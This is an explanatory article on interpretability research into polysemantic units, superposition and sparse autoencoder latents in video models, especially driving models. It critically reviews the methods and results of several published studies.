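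Fusi and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. With only $s$ and $t$, the four situations lie in a plane, and no straight line separates the crossing turns from the others. A third neuron that adds $s$ and $t$ doesn't help, because the points still lie in a plane. The nonlinear neuron $c$ moves one point out of the plane, so a flat surface can separate the two groups.

In this example, $c$ responds to left turns in Britain but not in Germany, so it would look like an unreliable left-turn detector. A neuron that computes the final column would respond to left turns in Germany and right turns in Britain. It has two opposite triggers if we go by the action labels, but it represents a single concept that matters for deciding when to give way.

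The benefit of conjunctive neurons grows with the number of values each variable can take. EgoManeuver has 96 combinations of lateral and longitudinal actions. By the reasoning of Fusi and colleagues, neurons that each track only one of the two actions could span at most 21 dimensions across these combinations, while conjunctive neurons could span all 96. The number of ways a linear readout can divide the combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

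Extra dimensions also have a drawback, because noise along the irrelevant ones can cause errors in a readout trained on few examples. Fusi and colleagues therefore expect the brain to discard some distinctions and keep others. A driving model has a similar problem, because there would be very few clips for training a neuron to detect U-turns while accelerating.

Fusi and colleagues review brain recordings that support high-dimensional representations, but the later study *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both cortical areas. The XOR argument also doesn't imply that most mixed neurons in a driving model are conjunctive, because a network with many nonlinear layers can compute a combination shortly before the layer that uses it.

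### Features that need more than one dimension

So far each feature has had one direction, but some features may need two or more dimensions. For example, a car's change of heading at a junction is an angle, $\theta$, which a model could represent as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Going straight on is $(1,0)$, a left turn $(0,1)$, a U-turn $(-1,0)$ and a right turn $(0,-1)$. A unit whose direction lies halfway between straight on and left responds with 0.71 to both of those actions and with −0.71 to U-turns and right turns. The unit looks polysemantic, although the plane represents a single quantity, the change of heading.

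Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, distinguish reducible features from irreducible ones, which are truly multidimensional. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or that are never active together, such as dog breeds.

By this definition, the four headings above are reducible, because one coordinate is always zero when the other isn't. Junctions at other angles add points on the rest of the circle, where both coordinates are nonzero. Whether a feature counts as multidimensional can therefore depend on the range of data as well as the model.

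Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and plotting what each group reconstructed. In two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plots showed the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles, a pattern they would have missed by examining the latents one at a time.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles, with prompts that ask, for example, which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday problems correctly. They then replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, and guessing would solve about 7. A geometric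 arrangement is therefore not enough evidence that a model uses it for a given task.

The result prompted Olah to clarify the linear representation hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The hypothesis had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add together and scale with intensity. Olah considers the second much more important, and a circular feature can satisfy it. Each point on the circle still has its own direction, so researchers can probe for "Tuesday" or steer towards it. But no direction is special, and an SAE could divide the circle in many ways.

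Olah suggests that continuity is evidence for a multidimensional feature, for instance if the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early" and "very late" on a given day lie closer to the previous and next day, respectively. A similar test for a driving model could check whether the representation of a junction at 45 degrees lies between those of going straight and turning left.

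It is unclear how common such features are. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) lists curves, loops and doughnut shapes that researchers have found in language models. But Engels and colleagues found fewer interpretable examples than they expected and couldn't explain why. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that much of the structure in a language model is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes.

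Peng and colleagues defend a theory of one-dimensional "atomic" features, under which an SAE with suitable sparsity should recover the most common atoms first and keep them as it gets wider. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every wider SAE. Some general features disappeared at medium widths and returned at larger ones, so the feature splitting described earlier may sometimes be temporary.

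These results suggest that many features are stable, but they don't rule out circles among the rest. The proof that atomic features are unique also assumes that they occur in all combinations up to a certain size, which isn't true of left and right turns. Even so, the results support comparing a driving model's latents across dictionaries of different widths, as suggested earlier.

### Who decides what is related?

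The classic example of a unit whose varied triggers share one meaning comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In 2021, Goh and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, including one that responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These images look almost nothing alike, but people easily recognise their common subject.

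They compared these neurons to the "Jennifer Aniston" neurons that neuroscientists found in the human brain. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes such a neuron as responding to the conjunction of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired", but to none of these alone. Whether a neuron represents one concept or a conjunction can therefore depend on the level of description.

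A serious objection to the idea of polysemanticity is that people judge which concepts are unrelated, and a model's categories may differ from theirs. Elhage and colleagues rely on such a judgment when they describe polysemanticity as packing "many unrelated concepts" into one neuron. Claflin (2026) makes a related argument about language models in *Feature Integration Spaces*. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about the combination, such as "fashionable", instead of storing two separate ideas.

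It is just as easy to mistake several concepts for one. People can find a theme for almost any set of triggers, and "reacting to the road ahead" would cover nearly everything a driver does. A plausible description therefore can't establish that a unit represents one concept.

A better test of whether several triggers form one concept is whether the model's later layers treat the unit's activation the same way whichever trigger caused it. CLIP has a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". When Goh and colleagues added dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle, the model classified the photograph as a piggy bank, so the text had much the same effect on the output as a real piggy bank would.

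In the six-action code described earlier, by contrast, the effect of neuron 1 depends on which other neurons are active. If all the neurons are off, raising neuron 1's activation by 1 changes no readout. During acceleration, the same change turns on the readouts for a left turn and a left lane change. During a left turn, it turns on the readouts for braking and a left lane change. A neuron that represents leftward rotation should push the planned path to the left in all three situations.

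Claflin's experiment shows how hard it is to get clear results from a real network. Claflin fixed the activation of a unit that seemed to combine formality and emotion, and measured how this changed the language model's probabilities for certain words. The effect on words that were both casual and emotional differed from what the two properties would predict separately ($p = 0.027$). But this unit was the most sensitive of 7,500 candidates, and nonlinear combinations accounted for only 4.5% of the method's correction to the SAE's reconstruction.

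The answer can also depend on the layer. A planner might slow the car in the same way for a red light and a pedestrian, and a unit in a late layer could represent both as a reason to brake. An earlier layer would still need to distinguish them, because the car may have to wait for the light to change after the pedestrian has crossed.

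## What has been found inside video models?

Researchers have found units that are used for several actions in models that recognise sports and hand movements, but they haven't shown that these units mix unrelated features. No published study appears to trace one neuron in a driving video model to several unrelated driving actions. The work on other video models is still useful, partly because it shows how easily a unit can seem to mix unrelated features when it doesn't.

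### From shared neurons to shared concepts

Early networks for recognising actions often had two streams, one for a colour image and one for optical flow, which gives the speed and direction of movement at each pixel. In *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018) examined neurons in the layer where the two streams first meet. For each neuron, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted both inputs to increase its activation.

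Two of the neurons seemed to respond to both yo-yos and nunchucks, and others to several ball sports, such as football and table tennis. Feichtenhofer and colleagues inferred this from how the adjusted inputs looked and did not measure responses to clips of each action. The pairings suggest that the neurons detect features the actions share. Yo-yos and nunchucks both swing from a hand, so a neuron that detects swinging objects would respond to both.

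Another neuron seemed to detect billiards but responded strongly to two kinds of motion. When the researchers favoured inputs that changed slowly, it responded most strongly to circles moving in straight lines. Without that restriction, it responded most strongly to motion bursting outwards, like balls scattering after a shot. One neuron can therefore respond strongly to two quite different inputs that belong to the same action.

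In the same study, the network's output for "applying lipstick" also increased with eye movement, presumably because people in the training clips moved their eyes while applying lipstick but kept them still while applying eye make-up.

*A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) measured whether neurons depend on appearance, motion or both. The researchers made pairs of clips that share only motion or only appearance. Some pairs show the same movement in visual styles with different colours and textures, and others contain the same frames in different random orders. For each neuron, they averaged the activation over each clip and calculated how strongly the averages for the two clips in a pair correlate across many pairs.

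| Type of neuron | Correlation when the style changes | Correlation when the order changes |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Dynamic | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Joint | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Residual | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

Most single-stream networks trained on Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 human actions, had mainly static and joint neurons in their final layer. One network had only static and joint neurons after training on Kinetics-400, but dynamic and residual ones appeared when it was trained on Something-Something v2 (SSv2). Some SSv2 actions differ only in their motion, such as moving an object left to right or right to left.

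A joint neuron may combine appearance and motion, but it may also respond to a single feature that remains when the visual style or the frame order changes. For example, a neuron that detects the outline of a bicycle could have similar values after either change, so it would count as joint even though it doesn't use motion.

Kowal, Dave and colleagues, in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, looked for concepts in groups of activations instead, because a single neuron can't explain a representation spread over many. Their method divides each video's activations into connected regions of space and time, then groups similar regions from different videos. In a version of VideoMAE trained to classify SSv2 actions, the most important concept for "dropping something into something" covers the object until it falls, then both the object and its container. Together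 these mark a single event, although someone who listed them separately might call the concept a mixture.

They also searched for concepts shared by four video models with different training. They measured overlap by dividing the region that all four had in common by the total region that any of them covered. They found 40 matching sets with an average overlap of about 17%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets. This is far from a perfect match, but it suggests that these concepts don't come only from one model's random starting weights. The method doesn't show whether the neurons behind a concept also respond to something else.

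### Do video latents follow action labels?

Dokme and Vishwanath trained their SAEs with 6,144 latents and $k = 64$ on two encoders (models that turn video into activation vectors): the image model DINOv2 and the video model VideoMAE. The main experiments used 10,000 clips from SSv2, a dataset of people handling everyday objects, and additional experiments used Kinetics-400.

Each clip in SSv2 has one of 174 template labels, such as "Pushing [something] from left to right". To measure a latent's action purity, Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that activated it most and counted how many shared the most common template. Across 50 top latents from the standard SAE for DINOv2, the average was 1.36 out of 8, and the best latent reached 3. An SAE whose training also encouraged neighbouring patches to activate similar latents had the highest average, 1.74, and its best latent reached 4.

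These figures are close to what chance would produce. The lowest possible count is 1, when all eight clips have different templates. Eight clips drawn at random would average about 1.15 if all templates were equally common, and more if some were more common than others. Most of these latents therefore don't correspond to a single action label.

Low purity can have causes other than superposition, though. SSv2's templates name the action and leave out the object, so a latent that detects only cups would have low purity, as would the latent for flat surfaces mentioned earlier. Some templates also describe nearly the same movement, so a latent for a hand moving right could respond to several of them.

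### Measuring similarity instead of counting labels

The MonoSemanticity score avoids action labels by asking whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, developed it for images. A separate encoder turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The unit's activations are rescaled so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If $a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is

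$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}.$$

This is the average similarity between pairs of clips, with the most weight given to pairs in which both clips strongly activate the unit. Suppose two braking clips have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to a lane-change clip.

| Activation on the two braking clips | Activation on the lane-change clip | Score |
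|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment with 1,000 questions. For each question, people saw two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single concept. Their choices matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 100% for the largest differences.

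In several layers of CLIP, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. Some of this gap may come from the rescaling. If a neuron's values spread evenly around the middle of its range, an ordinary image gets a rescaled activation of about 0.5, and the many pairs of ordinary images outweigh the few pairs that activate the neuron strongly. A latent is zero on most images, so those images don't affect its score. A low score for a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the images that activate it most strongly are unrelated.

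The score also depends on how similar the images are by the encoder's measure, which may not match the concepts in the model. The CLIP neuron for spiders and Spider-Man could score poorly because its triggers look so different, while a latent that merges braking with turning could score well because clips of the two often look alike. In the toy experiments described earlier, too small a $k$ merged features that occur together. High scores for merged latents may help explain why Pach and colleagues still found higher scores overall with smaller $k$, even down to $k = 1$.

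### Why 0.97 and 0.36 both became 0.68

Dokme and Vishwanath used the MonoSemanticity score on video and found that it depends on which encoder measures the similarity of clips. They first used the same encoder that the SAE was trained on. The standard SAE's latents then averaged about 0.97 for VideoMAE and 0.36 for DINOv2, which would suggest that VideoMAE's latents are much purer. When they used CLIP to measure similarity for both encoders, both scores were 0.68.

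The original gap probably reflects how each encoder arranges its vectors. Suppose every clip's vector contains the same large component. Two clips with the vectors $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they share nothing else. Without the shared component, their similarity would be 0. If VideoMAE's vectors have a large shared component, almost any latent would get a high score, even if it responded to unrelated clips.

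Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that the two encoders' latents are equally monosemantic. The CLIP scores don't establish this, because they range only from 0.668 to 0.683 across both encoders and six kinds of SAE. SSv2 clips tend to show hands and household objects, so CLIP may give most pairs a similarity near 0.68 whatever the latents respond to. Shuffling each latent's activations among the clips and recalculating the score could test this. If the score stayed near 0.68, the original score would provide little information about the latent.

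Dokme and Vishwanath describe the problem as a limitation of the method they took from Pach and colleagues. But Pach and colleagues' main experiments scored latents from CLIP and other models using similarities from DINOv2, rather than each model's own similarities. Using the same separate encoder for all models makes the scores easier to compare, though they still depend on the encoder chosen.

### What the ablations show

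Dokme and Vishwanath also tested which latents help to recognise actions. They trained a linear classifier to predict the SSv2 template from DINOv2's latents, then set the latents with the largest weights to zero without retraining the classifier. As a control, they set the same number of random latents to zero. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for the standard SAE and for a "temporal" SAE, which is also trained to activate similar latents for a patch in consecutive frames.

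| Latents removed | Standard SAE, largest weights | Standard SAE, random | Temporal SAE, largest weights | Temporal SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Removing ten latents from the temporal SAE nearly halved accuracy, and Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that temporal training concentrates information about actions in a few latents. However, removing 90 more raised accuracy from 10.9% to 16.1%, which couldn't happen if the first ten held information the classifier could get nowhere else. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute a similar partial recovery in the standard SAE to interactions between positive and negative weights. Part of the drop may therefore come from upsetting the balance between the classifier's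 positive and negative weights.

The ablations also changed only the classifier's input, not DINOv2 itself, so they can't show whether DINOv2 uses these latents. The overall accuracies don't show whether one latent matters for several actions, either. Testing that would require removing latents one at a time and measuring how accuracy changes for each template.

Another control raises doubts about using classification to judge latents. Dokme and Vishwanath trained an SAE with fixed, random decoder directions, so only its encoder could learn. It explained 58% of the variance in activations averaged over each clip, compared with 91% for an SAE that learned its directions. Yet the classifier was almost equally accurate with both, at 19.6% and 19.7%. Random directions are unlikely to match DINOv2's features, so good classification doesn't show that an SAE has found them.

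The same caution applies to their search experiment, which used a text description to retrieve a matching clip. With DINOv2, the first result was correct 4.6% of the time using the original activations, 13.0% using the standard SAE's latents, and 5.4% using the SAE's reconstruction, which has 768 numbers like the original. Dokme and Vishwanath suggest that latents correspond more closely to words because each encodes a single concept. But since the reconstruction did only slightly better than the original activations, most of the improvement may come from having 6,144 numbers to work with.

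### How time can create false mixtures

A video unit can also appear to respond to unrelated actions because of how researchers summarise its activity over time. For example, a unit that responds only to turning may also seem to respond to braking if drivers often brake and then turn within one clip.

Examining the unit at each time step helps, because it should be inactive while the car only brakes. This is less reliable in VideoMAE, where attention can bring information from later frames into earlier tokens, so a token from the first half of the clip may already contain information about the turn. DINOv2 processes frames separately, so it avoids this problem but can't measure movement between frames.

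Researchers often reduce a unit's values to a single number per clip, and the choice of number can change which actions seem to activate the unit. For example, a unit might be 1 when the car rotates left and −1 when it rotates right. In a lane change, the car rotates one way and then the other, so the unit's mean over the clip can be near 0 even though its maximum is 1.

| Action | Activation at four time steps | Average | Maximum |
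|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left lane change | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right lane change | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right turn | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 |

The neuron's average activation shows no response to lane changes. Its maximum activation is equally high for left turns and for lane changes in either direction, which makes the neuron look polysemantic. But its full sequence of activations shows that it responds to a single feature, the car's rotation.

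A TopK SAE introduces another error, because a latent can switch off when its score has barely changed. Suppose only one of the 64 places is left, and two latents score 0.51 and 0.50. The first is active, but if the scores swap in the next frame, it drops to zero. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute a loss of continuity between frames in the standard SAE to this switching. The average correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 in the original DINOv2 activations and 0.277 in the latents, a reduction of 36%. Part of this reduction may arise because latents are zero most of the time, which makes them hard to compare with neurons.

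A latent can look mixed because whether it switches on depends on everything else in the scene. For example, a latent that responds weakly to road surface might be among the top K only when few other features are present. It could then be active when the car waits at an empty junction and when it changes lane on a quiet motorway, but not in busy traffic. The actions it appears to respond to would partly reflect which scenes contain fewer features. Comparing its scores before the TopK step would show whether it responds more strongly to those actions.

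Smoothing the latents after training didn't solve the problem. The best of three attempts raised the correlation only to 0.280, and all three cut classification accuracy to about 8% or less. Training the SAE to keep its latents stable worked better. The temporal SAE reached a correlation of 0.299, and a version that also used Matryoshka groups reached 0.462, higher than that of the original activations. But that version explained only 28% of the variance, compared with 45% for the standard SAE.

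These methods compare the same position in consecutive frames, so they work best when the camera is still, as it usually is in SSv2. On Kinetics-400, which has more camera motion, classifiers were right 33.3% of the time using DINOv2's original activations, 30.5% using the temporal SAE and 28.3% using the standard SAE. Dokme and Vishwanath consider camera motion the most likely reason the temporal SAE did worse than the original activations.

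In driving video, the camera moves almost constantly. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres during one of V-JEPA 2's 0.2-second time steps, so the same patch may show a different piece of road at each step. A latent for lane markings could switch on and off at that patch because the markings pass through it. Low continuity in driving video therefore does not by itself show that the TopK step is the cause.

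Camera motion can also make different situations produce the same movement in the image. When a car turns right, the scene moves left across the image. When the car is waiting at a junction, a lorry crossing in front of it can also move left. A unit that detects leftward image motion would respond to both, so its action labels would include turning right and standing still. It would be a shared-cause feature, and its two triggers would look unrelated only if we ignored the image motion.

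### Tools for studying other video models

Joseph and colleagues released Prisma, a toolkit that could help researchers extend this work. It lets users record and change activations inside two more video models, ViViT and V-JEPA, and train SAEs on those activations. V-JEPA is the predecessor of the model that Bao and colleagues used to classify driving actions. But the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues analyse most closely are for images.

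Their results with CLIP also suggest trying larger values of $k$ on video. SAEs without a fixed $k$ used more than 500 latents per image patch, while comparable SAEs for the language model GPT-2 used 12 to 74 per token. A $k$ of 64 may still be enough for DINOv2, because each patch in that version of CLIP covers about five times the area of a DINOv2 patch.

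## What can activations alone show?

Recordings of a unit's activations can rule out some explanations of why it responds to several driving actions. They can't establish superposition, because different explanations often predict the same recordings. Researchers developed the tests in this section mostly on language and image models, so the driving examples illustrate how the tests would work and are not results.

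### The whole range of activations

Researchers usually interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this misses in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image in a large test set. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 100 for 1.5%. Even the top 10% of images accounted for less than a third.

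A neuron's weaker activations can also have different causes from its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only the images that activated it most would call it a snow detector. The two triggers may be related, though, since dogs pull sleds over snow.

The top examples also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the top sentences for one neuron in the language model BERT shared a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern differed between datasets. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in another language model that responds to many unrelated phrases, but in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

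A better sample includes clips from every level of activation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) partly does this for text by sampling from several high percentiles of a unit's activation. It then groups similar samples and has a language model describe each group, so one unit can receive several descriptions.

The sample also has to account for how common each action is. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 clips and a latent that responds equally often to braking for a light and to lane changes.

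| Action | Clips | Share of these clips in which the latent is active | Active clips | Share of all active clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 8,400 | 4% | 336 | 34% |
| Braking for a light | 1,500 | 40% | 600 | 61% |
| Lane change | 100 | 40% | 40 | 4% |

The third column shows that this latent responds to lane changes as readily as to braking. A random selection of active clips, however, would make it look like an unreliable braking detector.

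Rare actions also distort the scores used to match units with concepts. In this example, a detector that never responded would be 99% accurate for lane changes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) finds that accuracy fails basic checks for this reason, while F1 passes. But F1 still depends on the mix of clips. The latent's F1 for lane changes is 0.07 here, but it would be 0.43 with 100 clips of each kind. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of research papers, although titles caused less than half of its activations and section headings caused the rest.

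With a balanced sample, an engineer can plot the unit's activation against a measured quantity such as the car's rate of rotation. If clips with different labels fall on one curve, a shared cause becomes more likely, though two separate features could also both grow stronger with rotation.

### Neither action, one action, or both

Clips that combine two actions help to distinguish a unit that adds up separate features from one that detects their combination. Let $r(A)$ be the unit's average response when only action A occurs, $r(B)$ when only B occurs, $r(AB)$ when both occur and $r(0)$ when neither does. The interaction is

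$$r(AB) - r(A) - r(B) + r(0).$$

| Kind of unit | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Responds to either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Conjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Superposition predicts an additive response, but so does a dictionary that is too narrow. For the merged turning and braking latent described earlier, the interaction is 1.38 − 0.85 − 0.53 = 0. A shared cause can produce either a zero or a negative interaction. Braking and climbing a hill both slow the car. A unit that tracks how quickly the car slows would be roughly additive, while a unit that detects only whether it is slowing would give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

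Thresholds can change the result. Suppose two features each add 1 to a neuron's score, so the score is 0 when neither is present, 1 when only one is, and 2 when both are.

| What happens to the scores | Recorded responses | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| A bias subtracts 0.5, then ReLU removes negative values | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | +0.5 |
| A bias subtracts 1, then ReLU removes negative values | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
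| The response can't exceed 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| The engineer records the maximum over a clip in which the car brakes first and turns later | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

With a bias of −1, the neuron looks perfectly conjunctive because it sends a signal to later layers only when both features are present. In that sense it is conjunctive, but it produces this response by adding two separate features.

TopK can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of an SAE with $k = 1$, the mixed braking latent's scores were additive: 0.62 for turning, 0.79 for braking and 1.41 for both. But when the car only turned, TopK kept the turning latent and set the braking latent to 0. The braking latent's recorded activations were therefore 0, 0.79 and 1.41, which gives an interaction of +0.62.

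Researchers can avoid these errors by calculating the interaction at a single moment in the clip, using the scores before the ReLU or TopK step, but this doesn't undo nonlinear steps in earlier layers.

A bigger problem is that some pairs of actions, such as braking for a light and changing lane, rarely happen together. The toy models suggest that networks put such pairs in superposition, so the test is hardest to run on the pairs most likely to be superposed.

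Even when all four kinds of clip exist, the actions may differ in strength. If drivers brake only 60% as hard in turns as on straight roads, an additive unit could give 0, 1, 1 and 1.6, for a false interaction of −0.4. One remedy is to fit a regression:

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_B B + \beta_{AB} AB + \gamma s,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are 1 if the action occurs and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the measured deceleration. The interaction is then $\beta_{AB}$.

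Oikarinen and Weng use a related model for images. They describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts and fit the weights to its whole range of activations, instead of classing it as on or off. Their model has no product term such as $AB$, so it assumes that the concepts' contributions add. Including product terms would test that assumption.

The estimate also needs many clips, because it combines the errors of four averages. If each average has a standard error of 0.1, the interaction has a standard error of 0.2. This error can be much larger if few clips show one of the combinations.

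### Can the rest of the layer tell the actions apart?

If a neuron stores braking and changing lanes in superposition, other neurons must carry the information that distinguishes the two actions. An engineer can look for this information by collecting clips of both actions in which the neuron has about the same activation, then training a linear classifier on the activations of the layer's other neurons to distinguish the actions.

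In the six-action code described earlier, neuron 1 has the same value for a left turn as for braking at a light. The other three neurons are 1, 0, 0 for braking and 0, 1, 0 for the turn, so the classifier would make no mistakes.

The classifier is more informative when it fails. If it does no better than chance despite plenty of clips, the layer probably doesn't represent the two actions as separate features, so superposition can't explain why the neuron responds to both. If it succeeds, the neuron may still have a single meaning. For example, a neuron for leftward rotation would respond to both left turns and left lane changes, and the classifier could tell them apart using other neurons that represent junctions and lane markings.

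The classifier can also succeed for irrelevant reasons. EgoManeuver combines seven datasets, and if most lane changes came from one of them, the classifier could learn to recognise that dataset's camera. The two sets of clips should therefore have the same mix of sources, and the engineer should test the classifier on drives it hasn't seen. Testing on new drives is especially important because a linear classifier with 767 inputs can almost always separate a few hundred training clips perfectly, even if the labels are random.

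Gurnee and colleagues ran an early version of this kind of test using sparse probing, which limits a linear classifier to a small number of neurons. They searched for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One feature was the phrase "social security", which has a different meaning from its two words taken separately. Three neurons in the same layer responded to the phrase, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text the researchers examined. They believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

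If a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, that doesn't prove the feature is in superposition. A model might detect athletes with a separate neuron for each sport, or it might represent a living female footballer with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football". In both cases, a probe using one neuron would do badly and a probe using several would do well. Researchers can recognise the first case because only one of the neurons responds to each athlete. The second case is harder to tell from superposition because all three neurons respond together, much as they would if the feature were in superposition.

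Checking what else activates the neurons the probe selects can also help show whether the code is compositional. In a compositional code, each of these neurons should have one recognisable meaning, such as "junction ahead". In the six-action code, by contrast, neuron 2 distinguishes braking from a left turn but also responds to right turns and right lane changes. This comparison is only as reliable as the interpretation of the neurons.

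*DUNE* (2026) starts similarly with image models but doesn't need labels. It finds the image regions where a unit is most active, collects the whole layer's activation vector at each one, and looks for different concepts among the vectors.

When an SAE latent responds to both braking and lane changes, an engineer can compare the model's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions. If a classifier can separate the two actions using the original vectors but not the reconstructions, the SAE has lost the distinction. If it can separate them using both, the latent may still conflate the two actions, because other latents in the reconstruction could preserve the difference.

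### Retraining the dictionary

If a latent with two triggers becomes two latents in a wider dictionary, the narrower dictionary may have merged two features. This is weak evidence, though, because wider dictionaries also split single features and combine separate ones.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary width gives the right set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on the language model GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and copied latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error by adding information it lacked, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure",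 while the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other copied latents increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

The larger dictionaries had a different problem, which is that one latent can combine several of the network's features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. An SAE with six latents needs two active latents for a blue square, one for the colour and one for the shape. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined latents.

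A narrow SAE for a driving model might have one latent for left turns. A wider one might have two, one for left turns while slowing and another for left turns at a steady speed. The split wouldn't mean that the model stores two kinds of left turn as separate features.

To see whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs. It approximated each direction using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, it approximated the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein using meta-latents for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of the meta-latents for one latent, a language model picked that latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

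The angle between the new latents hints at which kind of split occurred. If the narrow SAE merged two features that the model stores at right angles, the new latents should also be roughly at right angles. If the wider SAE divided braking into braking behind a van and braking behind a bicycle, both new latents should contain the general braking direction. If that general part and the two specific parts are equally long and all at right angles to each other, the cosine between the new latents is 0.5 rather than 0. Real features may overlap, so the angle alone can't show which split occurred.

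Retraining with a different random seed tests whether a latent depends on the SAE's starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. It counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in SAEs with about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 for the larger Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear with a different seed.

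Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a match in the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs. The stable share fell from 62% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 80.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a steeper fall in stability over a wider range. With three seeds on Pythia-70M, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. At the first two settings, matched latents also responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. Both studies gave every SAE the same data in the same order, so latents may be less stable when the data or its order varies.

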